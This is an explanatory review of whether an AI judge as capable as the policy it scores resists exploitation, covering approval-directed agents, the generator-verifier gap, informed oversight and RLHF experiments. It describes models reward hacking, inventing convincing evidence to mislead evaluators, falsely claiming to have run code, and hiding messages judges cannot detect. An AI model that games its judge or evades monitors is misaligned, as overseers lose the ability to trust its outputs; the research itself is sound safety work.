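# Does a value judge as capable as the system optimizing against it resist exploitation?

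## The question and the terms it needs

A value judge is an AI model that estimates how good another model's output is. In one proposal for AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people would want them to do), the judge estimates whether people would approve of an output on ideal reflection. Ideal reflection means that they have learned the relevant facts, thought clearly and taken as long as they needed. Developers then train a second model to write outputs that raise the judge's estimate.

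Suppose a user asks how to divide a dead parent's estate between two children, one of whom gave up work to nurse the parent. The second model drafts an answer. The judge, a language model, reads the question and the draft and returns 0.7, its estimate of the probability that people would approve on reflection. Training then adjusts the second model so that its later drafts score higher. A later draft may score 0.9 because it weighs the two children's claims better, or because it cites a nonexistent inheritance rule in a tone that the judge mistakes for expertise. Training reinforces either draft equally because the score is the same.

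Few people would expect a judge much weaker than the model it scores to resist drafts of the second kind for long. The outcome is much less obvious when the two are equally capable.

### Where the proposal comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general strategy indirect normativity. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Indirect normativity* defines it as an attempt to specify an AI's values indirectly, for instance by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an early version, coherent extrapolated volition, in 2004. *Positive Alignment* (2026) summarizes it as the view that a superintelligent AI should work out what humanity would want if people were wiser, better informed and less confused, because their present wishes may be mistaken or self-destructive. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano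 (2012) tried to state such a goal precisely. He considered the result the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously end terribly, but he did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

Paul Christiano's later idea of approval-directed agents is closer to the case of the inheritance. Such an agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action after long consideration, and takes the action with the highest estimate. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* describes this idea as one foundation of his alignment work in the 2010s. Christiano also saw the danger that an overseer may rate an action highly because he misunderstands it, and that an agent that maximizes ratings may find such actions.

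Language models made it easier to imagine the overseer as software. Jan Leike's March 2023 post *A proposal for importing society's values* is subtitled "Building towards Coherent Extrapolated Volition with language models". *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* presents a related but more modest working system, in which a language model guides people through reflective dialogues about an agent's behavior, and each person's dialogues feed a separate reward model for that person.

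Approval direction also offered a reason for optimism, because an overseer who rates one action at a time only has to notice when that action is bad. Giving an AI a goal requires getting the goal right, which might take an overseer of enormous intelligence. Some supporters hoped that an overseer slightly more capable than the agent could notice bad actions, and that the two could then grow in ability together. The parity claim is that a judge only *as capable as* the system it scores keeps exploitation in check, which requires a little less of the judge.

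A judge's error can spread through a model's behavior without either model understanding it, because the training algorithm tries many outputs and reinforces the ones that score well. The intuitive case for the parity claim overlooks this. It holds that a judge can see through any trick an equally capable model can devise, especially if judging is easier than producing. The alignment researcher Alex Turner has argued that a strong enough search will find such errors in any learned judge. Even so, the parity claim could still hold if developers actually apply too little optimization to find them.

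### Optimizing against a judge

The policy is the AI system whose outputs the judge scores; some authors call it the optimizer. The judge can be a reward model, which developers train specifically to turn an output into a number, or a general language model given a prompt. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, uses a prompted judge that reads a mathematics problem and a proposed solution, then answers Yes or No to whether the final answer is correct. Wang turns this into a graded score by comparing how much weight the judge gives each word. A judge is frozen if nobody updates it while the policy trains.

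Wang's judge is also reference-free, meaning it sees the question and the candidate answer but no correct answer to compare with. This makes its task much harder. A grader that is given the correct answer only has to recognize a paraphrase of it, as *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out, and can grade questions it could not solve. A value judge has to be reference-free because nobody has an answer key for what people would approve of on ideal reflection.

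The simplest way to optimize against a judge is best-of-n sampling. The policy writes n outputs, the judge scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the judge also scores the policy's outputs, but an algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable.

Several of the experiments use a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. In Wang's setup, the policy writes eight answers to each problem. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If seven answers score 0.2 and one scores 0.9, the 0.9 answer is about two and a half standard deviations above the average, and the others are slightly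 below it. The update then pushes the policy strongly towards that answer. If the answer is wrong and the judge accepted it by mistake, the error gets the largest push in the group.

To say how far optimization has gone, researchers often report the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. For each output of the optimized policy, take the natural logarithm of the ratio between its probability under that policy and its probability under the starting policy; the average of these logarithms is the KL divergence, in units called nats. A policy that has not moved has a divergence of zero. For best-of-n sampling, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use the formula

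KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which gives about 0.6 nats for the best of 4, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10 for the best of 60,000. The measure grows slowly because each further nat requires almost three times as many samples. Gao and colleagues caution against using it to compare different methods of optimization, since a policy can move a long way in directions that have nothing to do with the score.

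Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, covers training in which a language model's judgments supply the reward. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which a language model picks the better of two outputs and developers train a reward model on its choices. It credits a 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues with introducing the technique. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) skips the reward model and uses a language model's verdicts directly as the reward. Constitutional training adds a written statement of principles, which a model applies when it gives feedback or produces training data. This method is in commercial use. *Constitutional AI Alignment* quotes Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as using its constitution "at various stages of the training process". A judge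 of idealized approval would fit into the same training loop, with a different question in its prompt.

### Measuring exploitation

Exploitation, or reward hacking, means raising the judge's score without raising the quality the score is meant to measure. Nobody can detect it from the judge's score alone, so experiments need both a proxy score, which the policy optimizes, and a more trusted reference score, which it does not. Gao and colleagues wanted human preferences as their reference but found them too expensive to collect in the quantities required, so they used a large reward model instead. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) compares final answers with an answer key that appears in no prompt and is not used in training.

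Overoptimization is a narrower term than exploitation. It refers to the stage at which the proxy score still rises while the reference score falls, usually after a period in which both rose. A policy can exploit its judge without reaching that stage if the judge's score rises while true quality stays the same.

When a judge accepts or rejects answers, its false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its true-positive rate is the share of correct answers it accepts. Zhou combines the two into an overall pass rate. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. It accepts 32 + 18 = 50 answers. If training then teaches the policy to write more convincing errors, so that the judge accepts 70% of the wrong answers, it accepts 32 + 42 = 74, even though the policy is right no more often than before.

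The false-positive rate depends on the acceptance threshold the experimenter chooses, but the AUC (area under the curve) does not. The AUC is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Both measures describe the judge's performance on a particular batch of answers. Training changes what the policy writes, so answers that were rare at the start may become common, and a judge that ranked the original batch well may rank the new batch badly.

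### Four meanings of "as capable"

The parity claim has no definite meaning until someone says in what respect the judge equals the policy. The judge might have as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), be as good at solving the task, be as good at telling good answers from bad, or have as much information about how the answer was produced.

Parameter counts are the easiest to compare and probably the least informative, because models of the same size from different developers can differ widely in skill. Even within one model, skill at solving problems need not bring equal skill at judging solutions. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) defines a solver as a model that takes a problem and returns a solution, and a verifier as a model that takes a problem and a solution and returns a verdict. Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026), in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise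 in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, describe a word problem about counting days in a month that GPT-4 solved correctly. When shown someone else's flawed solution to it, GPT-4 placed the first mistake at step 5, while human annotators had placed it at step 2. They also found a reverse case, in which GPT-4 failed to work out 1/a + 1/b from a + b = 7 and a³ + b³ = 42 but approved a correct solution. This case is weaker evidence, since a judge that approved everything would also have got it right.

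One pairing in Wang's experiments shows that a judge can match the policy in size and problem-solving ability without being reliable at judging its answers. The policy and the judge each had about 1.5 billion parameters. On 200 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, the policy solved 61% and the judge 60.5%. Yet before any training against the judge, its AUC on the policy's answers was only 0.677, meaning it ranked a correct answer above a wrong one about two times in three. At a threshold that accepted 80% of correct answers, it also accepted more than half of the wrong ones.

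It is unclear what it would mean for the judge and the policy to be equally good at judging, because the policy's job is to write answers. One could ask the policy to judge answers too and compare its verdicts with the judge's. Wang instead subtracts the log-odds of the policy's solving accuracy from the log-odds of the judge's AUC. The difference is usable for ranking judge-policy pairs, but a difference of zero means little, because a judge that guesses at random, with an AUC of 0.5, scores higher than any policy that solves fewer than half of the problems.

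A judge can have every skill the policy has and still lack information the policy has. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the policy reasons in a private chain of thought before it writes a visible response. The judge reads only the response, so it might not know that the policy guessed its last step. Kenton and colleagues also test the judge's skills separately, once by having it solve the problems itself and once by checking how well its verdicts track the correctness of the policy's answers.

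### Why the experiments use mathematics

Mathematics offers a reference score that is trustworthy and easy to compute. A program can compare final answers with the answer key thousands of times during training, so researchers can see when the judge's scores begin to diverge from the correct answers. In their main comparison, Kenton and colleagues keep the key out of training and use it only for measurement. They do this to imitate tasks that have no key, because developers who had one would train on it and would not need a judge.

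Value judgments are among the tasks they have in mind, and they warn that these "may behave differently". They suggest that without an objective anchor, a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive or flattering argument from a sound one. Value judgments are also harder to check than arithmetic. A judge that doubts a sum can do it itself and compare results, but if a judge of idealized approval forms its own opinion about the inheritance, that opinion is another estimate, open to the same mistakes as its first.

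A judge that a policy fails to fool in mathematics gives only limited reassurance about value judges. If the policy does fool the judge, that gives some reason to worry, but mathematical answers may be harder to judge than some questions of value, because a single wrong digit makes an otherwise good answer wrong, whereas much bad advice is obviously bad.

Outside mathematics, researchers need a substitute for the answer key, usually more human judgment. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a dataset in which models rate critiques of arguments and researchers compare the ratings with those of human experts. This comparison can show whether a judge agrees with experts, but not whether the experts would keep their ratings on ideal reflection, which nobody has completed. If the experts and the judge both overrate confident prose, a policy that learns to write confidently will raise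 both the proxy score and the reference score, and the result will look like an improvement.

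## Whether judging is easier than producing

The best theoretical argument for the parity claim is that recognizing a good answer takes less ability than producing one, so a judge as capable as the policy has more ability than it needs to judge the policy's answers. Researchers call this difference in difficulty the generator–verifier gap. The usual argument for the gap starts from computer science, where "easier" has an exact meaning.

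### Checking a solution and finding one

Suppose the task is to write 8,051 as a product of two smaller whole numbers. Dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and the later primes in turn takes 23 attempts to reach a factor, 83, but confirming the answer 83 × 97 takes only one multiplication. The difference grows with the size of the number. For the product of two 1,000-digit primes, *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) describes checking the factors as taking a split second and finding them as practically impossible.

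The two factors are a certificate, a short piece of evidence that lets anyone confirm the answer without repeating the search. The class NP consists, roughly, of the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly with the help of a certificate. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class P consists of the problems that a computer can solve quickly from scratch. If the two classes differ, some problems are harder to solve than to check. Most computer scientists believe that they differ (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*), though nobody has published a proof. The nearest result dates from November 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that researchers had treated as a warm-up since the late 1970s (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve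 been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not settle how much harder it is to find solutions than to check them. In October 2026 OpenAI published a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain problems in NP take exponentially long to solve, along with a version for the proof checker Lean. Such a disproof would force researchers to revisit some assumed limits on how quickly a computer can find solutions, though, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, it would not make P equal to NP.

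*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the same idea to language models. It treats a solution as a chain of deductions from the premises to the conclusion. The policy has to find the chain, while the judge only has to check whether each step follows. If a ten-step problem has five plausible moves at each step, the policy faces almost ten million possible chains, while the judge has ten steps to check. This comparison assumes that the judge can recognize a valid step. Language models often fail at this, as GPT-4 did when it misidentified where the first mistake occurred in a solution to a problem it could solve.

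### Where the asymmetry seems to hold

Jan Leike extends the point beyond formal problems in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, a defense of OpenAI's research strategy. Spectators can tell who is winning a game they could never play well, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could not build. If evaluation is easier than generation, Leike argues, humans with AI assistance have an advantage over "similarly smart AI generators". This is close to the parity claim, except that the judge is a human with AI assistance.

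His most detailed example is peer review at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and four reviews take about 12 hours in total, yet separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. But two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Committees can also agree because they overrate the same kind of bad paper.

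Leike himself names exceptions. Writing one's own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. When buyers cannot evaluate a product, as with nutritional supplements, low-quality goods often flood the market. He also warns that inputs built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. For example, someone who controls only the random numbers in a training run can plant a hidden flaw in the resulting model, and a reviewer who has never heard of this trick will miss it. He is also unsure that reviewing code is easier than writing it when the reviewer is not allowed to run it. Similarly, a value judge cannot try out the advice about the estate to see how the family fares.

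In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, AI researcher Jason Wei compares how hard tasks are to check with how hard they are to do. He puts solving Sudoku and building websites among the tasks that are much easier to check than to do. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years. Preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to grade, and a good set of tests does the same for a program.

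Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training an AI on a task depends on how verifiable the task is, and he lists five properties that make a task verifiable. A value judge offers three of them: it scores an output in seconds, can score many at once, and gives graded scores, so one draft can rank slightly above another. The other two are agreement about what a good solution is and a close correlation between score and quality. People often disagree on questions of value, and nobody knows how closely the judge's scores correlate with quality. Training against a value judge may therefore be fast and efficient without improving the advice.

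### Wentworth's objection

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, alignment researcher John Wentworth rejects the general principle that checking a solution is easier than finding one. People who think about P and NP often deal with problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as solving an equation or guessing a password, because NP is defined as the class of such problems. He argues that P ≠ NP would therefore show only that checking is easier than finding within that class, and would give no reason to expect the same of problems outside it.

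His counterexample is that anyone can write a program that eventually halts, such as a single line that prints a word, but no algorithm can correctly decide whether every program halts. A commenter on the post proposes a less extreme case by reversing the factoring example. Multiplying 83 by 97 produces a number with exactly two prime factors, but someone who sees only the product, 8,051, must factor it to confirm this.

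In both cases the producer could have made judging easier by supplying a certificate. Another commenter raises this objection, arguing that whoever writes the program should also supply a proof that it halts, and that the judge can return any proof it finds too hard to follow.

Paul Christiano makes a related reply in the comments. Anyone can make a pile of sand more than six inches tall by making it twelve inches tall, but checking whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies requires precise instruments and a careful definition of "tall". This does not make supervision hard, because the supervisor can ask for a taller pile. A supervisor who receives a program that might not halt can likewise ask for another. A value judge could similarly give a low score to any draft whose merit it cannot confirm, and training would then push the policy towards drafts that are plainly good.

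Wentworth answers that an adversary picks inputs to fool the judge. An input that succeeds does not look borderline, so the judge never thinks to send it back. Wentworth adds that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem.

Christiano replies that delegation requires only a "meaningful probability of being caught". He adds that a security flaw may be very hard to find but still easy to confirm once pointed out, and he asks for a counterexample. Wentworth answers that a lack of known counterexamples is weak evidence, because people would mostly fail to notice them even if they were common. He suggests looking for them in contests for writing obfuscated code. Christiano had already looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could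 recognize an attack fairly quickly once it was pointed out. He also recommends fields such as software, where an attacker can prove that a flaw is real by exploiting it. There is no comparable way to prove a flaw in an answer to a question of value.

A meaningful probability of being caught may deter a worker who could lose their job. It matters much less in best-of-n sampling, where rejecting a draft doesn't change the policy. If the policy produces a hundred flawed drafts, a judge that catches nine in ten still lets about ten through. In reinforcement learning, rejected drafts become less probable, which is closer to what Christiano has in mind, but flawed drafts that the judge accepts become more probable.

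Wentworth returned to the disagreement in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, where he guessed that Christiano thinks verification is generally "easy". Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that he and Christiano instead claim that verification is easier than generation. In Shah's view, any defects that refrigerator buyers haven't noticed matter little unless building a better refrigerator from scratch would take less effort than noticing them.

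Shah's reply is a good one for somebody deciding whether to delegate, since the alternative is doing the work themselves. The parity claim requires more, because a judge resists exploitation only if it is rarely wrong about the outputs that the policy learns to write. Verification must therefore be easy enough for the judge to do reliably, and being easier than production doesn't guarantee that. A judge might find assessing advice about an estate ten times easier than writing it and still approve an invented inheritance rule.

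### Measuring the gap in language models

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined the gap in a way that researchers can measure. A policy f writes many answers to each question, a judge g scores them, and the experimenters discard those with low scores. If J is the accuracy of a set of answers, then

gap(f, g) = J(f after filtering by g) − J(f).

The gap is the change in a policy's accuracy after the judge filters its answers. If accuracy rises from 40% to 46%, the gap is 6 percentage points. A positive gap means that mild selection by the judge raises true quality. In most of the tests, the same model wrote 128 answers to each question and judged them, so the policy and the judge had the same abilities.

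On two collections of mathematics problems, the smallest models had a gap of zero or below with nearly every method of judging. Medium-sized and large models always had a positive gap when they explained their verdicts before giving them. Song and colleagues also divided the gap by the room left for improvement. With some methods, this relative gap grew steadily with the computation used in a model's original training. This favors the parity claim, because filtering recovered a larger share of the possible improvement as policy and judge grew together. The absolute gains were modest. In one comparison, three methods of judging each raised the accuracy of a 72-billion-parameter model by 2.1 to 2.5 points, and keeping only the answers that passed all three raised it by 3.65.

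Trivia questions and small Sudoku puzzles gave very different results. The table lists accuracy in percent and gaps in percentage points for three sizes of Qwen-2, a family of open models.

| Parameters | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.87 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| 7 billion | 29.09 | 0.79 | 2.09 | −0.07 |
| 72 billion | 41.45 | 0.28 | 8.82 | 16.99 |

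Filtering hardly helped with trivia, presumably because a model that does not know a fact cannot recognize it either. On Sudoku, a standard example of a problem that is hard to solve but easy to check, filtering nearly tripled the largest model's accuracy. The smaller models gained nothing, although their puzzles were only four by four. Song and colleagues suspect that these models lacked the reasoning and planning needed to check a Sudoku. The gap that complexity theory describes between solving and checking helps a judge only if it can carry out the check.

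The gap shrank when Song and colleagues held the judge fixed and used a larger policy, because the larger policy's errors were harder to detect. When they ran knockout tournaments, in which the judge repeatedly chose the better of two answers, each round generally added less accuracy than the one before. They attribute this to the judge's errors, since answers that survive to the late rounds are more likely to be there because the judge was wrong about them. The gap also fell almost to zero within two or three rounds of retraining models on their own filtered answers.

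More recent work finds a gap on factual questions too. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognize each fact before they could produce it, and the difference usually disappeared with further training. They also asked GPT 5.4 about basketball games from around 2013. It gave the right score half the time. When checking scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of altered ones. These raw figures overstate the advantage of checking, since random guessing would answer half of all yes-or-no questions correctly but almost never produce the right score.

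The two studies also differ in where the wrong answers came from. Davidson and colleagues supplied them, whereas Song and colleagues had each model judge its own mistakes, which it had found plausible enough to write down. During training, a judge has to assess the policy's mistakes, so the smaller gap is probably the better guide when the judge and policy have similar knowledge.

Davidson and colleagues also retrained their models on a changed version of each fact. The models then produced only the new answer, but when asked to check answers, they accepted both the new and old ones. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 had a milder form of this problem with music charts. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. More reasoning did not fix the problem, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both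 correct and incorrect statements. A judge that would answer a question correctly can therefore still approve a wrong answer to it, and a policy can learn to give any wrong answer the judge approves.

### Judgments without a certificate

Parts of a draft about the inheritance are like the factoring problem in that they are easier to check than to produce. The judge can look up the rule the draft cites, redo the division of the money and see whether the draft mentions the years of nursing. An equally capable judge should be more than able to do this, and a policy that can't get invented rules past it has one fewer way to get a high score.

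No certificate shows that people would approve of the whole draft on reflection. They would approve only if it contained no serious error and left out nothing that would change their minds, and it is hard to certify that something is absent. A commenter on Wentworth's post argues that even when a plan hides no dangerous message, seeing the plan does not make that easy to verify. The commenter compares this to co-NP, the class of problems in which a "no" has a short certificate but a "yes" may not. Since one serious flaw is enough to condemn the draft, complexity theory gives more reason to expect judging to be easy when someone has shown the judge a flaw than when the judge must conclude that there are none. But people with different values may disagree about what counts as a flaw. If a critic objects that the draft gives a larger share to the child who did the nursing, the judge still has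 to decide whether that is a flaw.

Comparing value judgment to aesthetic taste gives more reason for hope. Davidson and colleagues treat aesthetic judgment as a separate category, and observe that people recognize the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose without being able to write it or explain it. Language models have also preferred the outputs of stronger models to their own. A value judge might recognize wise advice in the same way. Nobody can use the formula from *Mind the Gap* to measure whether it does, because the formula requires the true quality of the answers before and after filtering.

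## What a judge can miss even when it is smarter than the policy

A policy that cites a nonexistent inheritance rule may have some indication that it made the rule up. A judge with access to the statutes can check whether the rule exists, but a judge without them has to guess, however intelligent it is. Christiano calls the general problem informed oversight. The overseer has to figure out everything the agent knows about how good a proposed action is. If it can't, training may reward an action that the agent has reason to think is bad.

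### When maximizing the score is safe

jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, states the problem for a strong agent B that oversees a weaker agent A. A produces an output y with true value U(y), but the reward A receives is B(y), B's estimate of that value. From A's point of view, maximizing B(y) is the same as maximizing U(y) if B(y) is an efficient estimate relative to A.

The term comes from the economics of efficient markets. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent efficient relative to you if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict. Share prices are often wrong, for example, but hardly anyone can reliably say in which direction. For the judge, one can write the condition as

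E_A[B(y) − U(y)] = 0 for every y that A could produce,

where E_A is the average according to A's beliefs. A then expects each output to earn exactly what it is worth, so the output with the highest expected reward is also the one A believes to be best.

Suppose A can write an honest draft about the estate, which it thinks is worth 0.6, or a draft with an invented rule, which it thinks is worth 0.3. If the judge is efficient relative to A, A expects scores of 0.6 and 0.3 and does best by being honest. But if A can predict that the judge will miss the invented rule and overrate that draft by 0.4, it expects 0.7 for the dishonest draft and does best by submitting it. This can happen even if the judge is better than A at law, arithmetic and weighing the children's claims.

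The judge can make large errors and still meet the condition as long as A cannot foresee them, but the condition has to hold for everything A could write. A commenter on Arbital's article interprets efficiency as being "smarter in every way" and notes that people usually discuss systems that are smarter in *some* ways. If A knows more than the judge about even one subject, the condition fails.

A judge that meets the condition may still be unsafe to train against, because the condition covers only errors that A can predict. Training can also reinforce errors that neither model has noticed.

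### Why more intelligence does not secure the condition

Christiano first illustrated this with an overseer who wants an AI to create original art but cannot tell it from plagiarism. Suppose the AI takes the plot of an obscure novel and changes the names. Anyone who has both texts can see the copying in minutes. But an overseer who has only the new text doesn't know which novel to look for, so it would have to compare the text with everything the AI might have read, even if it is a far better writer than the AI.

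jessicat makes the point more sharply with a one-way function, which turns any string of bits into a code that is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. Suppose an output is valuable only if it is the code of some string beginning with 111. A picks such a string, computes its code and submits only the code. A knows that the output is good, but B sees what look like random bits. If A chose the remaining 100 bits of its string freely, B might have to try 2¹⁰⁰ strings, or about 10³⁰. Making B a thousand times faster would help it only as much as shortening A's string by ten bits.

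A can solve this problem by revealing the string. But suppose instead that an output is valuable only if it is *not* the code of a short string beginning with 111. A is supposed to submit random bits, and B cannot distinguish them from a code. jessicat's other example of this kind is a picture of a cat that may contain a hidden message. B has to give the picture the same score with or without a message, so training does not discourage the messages.

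A commenter on the Arbital copy of *Informed oversight* notes that these cases, like the co-NP problems mentioned earlier, allow a short proof only that an output is bad. The overseer therefore has to get the agent to volunteer arguments against its own output. Rewarding the agent for useful information might achieve this, but the commenter warns that if the agent also chooses the output, it would then choose outputs with a lot to disclose.

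These examples rely on secrets, but an agent can also stumble on an argument that its smarter overseer never considers. While drafting the advice about the estate, the policy might notice that the house carries a mortgage, so an apparently equal division leaves one child with most of the debt. If the draft omits the mortgage, the judge may not check for one. The judge could easily have understood the point, but it would have had to think of it among all the other things that might be wrong. Christiano adds that training gives an agent much practical knowledge about what works, and the overseer may not capture all of it by studying the same data in its own way.

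Christiano suggested in reply to Wentworth that an overseer could give a low rating to anything it does not understand. In discussions of informed oversight he is more doubtful, because some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, and an agent forbidden to take them will lose out to agents without that restriction. He also doubts that an overseer can tell which actions it understands, because almost any action has some consequences the overseer has not foreseen.

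### Letting the judge see the reasoning

jessicat considers letting B see A's thought processes as well as its output. B would then have all the information that A has, and B(y) could be efficient relative to A. The cost is that B must understand something about how A's mind works, and jessicat would prefer a solution that needs only weak assumptions about this. Christiano's version requires less than a complete account of the policy's workings, since the judge needs only the facts that the policy knows and that bear on the quality of its output.

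A judge can't always learn why the policy gave an answer by reading its reasoning. Many language models reason in ordinary words before they answer, so a judge might see that the policy had found no rule on inheritance and decided to cite one anyway. But *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) cites earlier findings that written reasoning often omits what drove a model's answer and sometimes contains misleading rationalizations. Asking the policy afterwards is also unreliable. In one of the paper's examples, a model falsely claimed to have run some code, then repeated the claim when the user asked about it.

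### One model with two outputs

Christiano has described a design that would give the judge the policy's knowledge without requiring anyone to interpret the policy's reasoning. One network has two outputs, a planner and a judge. The planner proposes plans and is trained on people's AI-assisted evaluations of their consequences. The judge answers questions about the plans and is trained on evaluations of whether its answers are accurate. Whatever the network learns about the world is in principle available to both. They also learn from the same data and receive the same results, so if the planner uses a calculator, the judge gets the answer too.

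A judge that could in principle recognize a problem may still fail to report it. Christiano says his research focuses on cases in which the planner implicitly understands something about a plan but the supervisor does not use that understanding in its answers. Having the judge answer the question itself first may bring out some of what it knows, but it may still not report a problem. Careful supervision can also be expensive. Christiano estimates that if the overseer costs ten times as much to run as the policy, it can score fewer than a tenth of the policy's outputs before it becomes the main expense.

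*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* tests a similar design on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. The researchers added an "observer" role that answers questions about what the model's ordinary assistant role did or would do. They trained it on questions whose answers they could check against the assistant's behavior. The observer shares the assistant's parameters and has access to the computation that produced the assistant's response.

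They then tested whether the observer could detect kinds of misconduct absent from its training, such as cheating on coding tasks and changing an ethical verdict to please the user. Without reasoning first, the observer reached an average AUC of 0.907, while two larger outside models trained on the same data reached only 0.684 and 0.647. This gap probably overstates the value of shared parameters, because an outside model that read the transcripts without that training reached 0.828. When the observer and an outside monitor both reasoned before answering, they scored almost the same, at 0.823 and 0.822.

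The observer did show a clear gain on flattery, even with reasoning. This is encouraging for value judges because a transcript contains only the verdict a model gave, not the one it would have given a user who stated no opinion. But the researchers did not train the assistant to score well with the observer, and they recommend against doing so because the assistant might learn to evade it. They also found that training the observer changed the assistant's behavior, and they think bad habits might spread from the assistant to the observer. The result therefore supports using a judge with inside knowledge as a monitor, but does not show whether such a judge would resist exploitation if it were used as a source of reward.

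### People who approved more wrong answers

If the judge sees only part of the situation, training favors whatever looks good in that partial view. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves a version of this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers usually train a reward model on people's judgments and then optimize a policy against it. A policy that is best at looking good to evaluators with a partial view, but is not truly the best, must show at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, it makes its results look better than they are. In overjustification, it sacrifices real quality to make a good impression. A draft about the estate could show deceptive inflation by hiding a weak point, and overjustification by spending three pages defending an obvious one.

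Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for such effects in people who were surely more capable overall than the models they judged, which had about 7 billion parameters. In one task, a model read a passage averaging 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

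For the questions, Wen and colleagues trained against two reward models. One imitated people's evaluations of arguments about such passages, and the other imitated the general preferences of chatbot users. For the programs, they based the reward on whether each program passed its two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

They then hired 35 people to evaluate answers and 10 students to evaluate programs, with 250 questions for each task. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from before or after training. They had three minutes to judge each answer and could read the passage, or ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Correctness barely changed, but approval rose in every case. The table gives the change in approval in percentage points and the evaluators' error rates on outputs from before and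 after training.

| Reward used in training | Change in approval | All errors | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and tended to pass every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators did make an effort, using their full three minutes on the answers and spending slightly longer on programs from the trained model. When Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and their errors misled people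 far less often.

### What the reward model never saw

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (2026), inspected the code and found that the reward models for the question-answering task were never given the passage, so they could reward plausible arguments but couldn't check the answers. The code also cut off the policy's copy of the passage so early that nearly nine in ten examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The policy could therefore learn very little from training except how to sound right. In a replication of the original training, it learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time.

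Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both it and the policy the full story. They also switched to a newer policy model that could handle the longer text, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

In a further run, Chandna and colleagues withheld the text again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing information therefore explains why the policy could not learn to be right, but the decline in accuracy must have depended partly on the older model or the prompts. Because the decline disappeared, Chandna and colleagues consider the reward hacking gone, though a rising score with flat accuracy still counts as exploitation under the broader definition.

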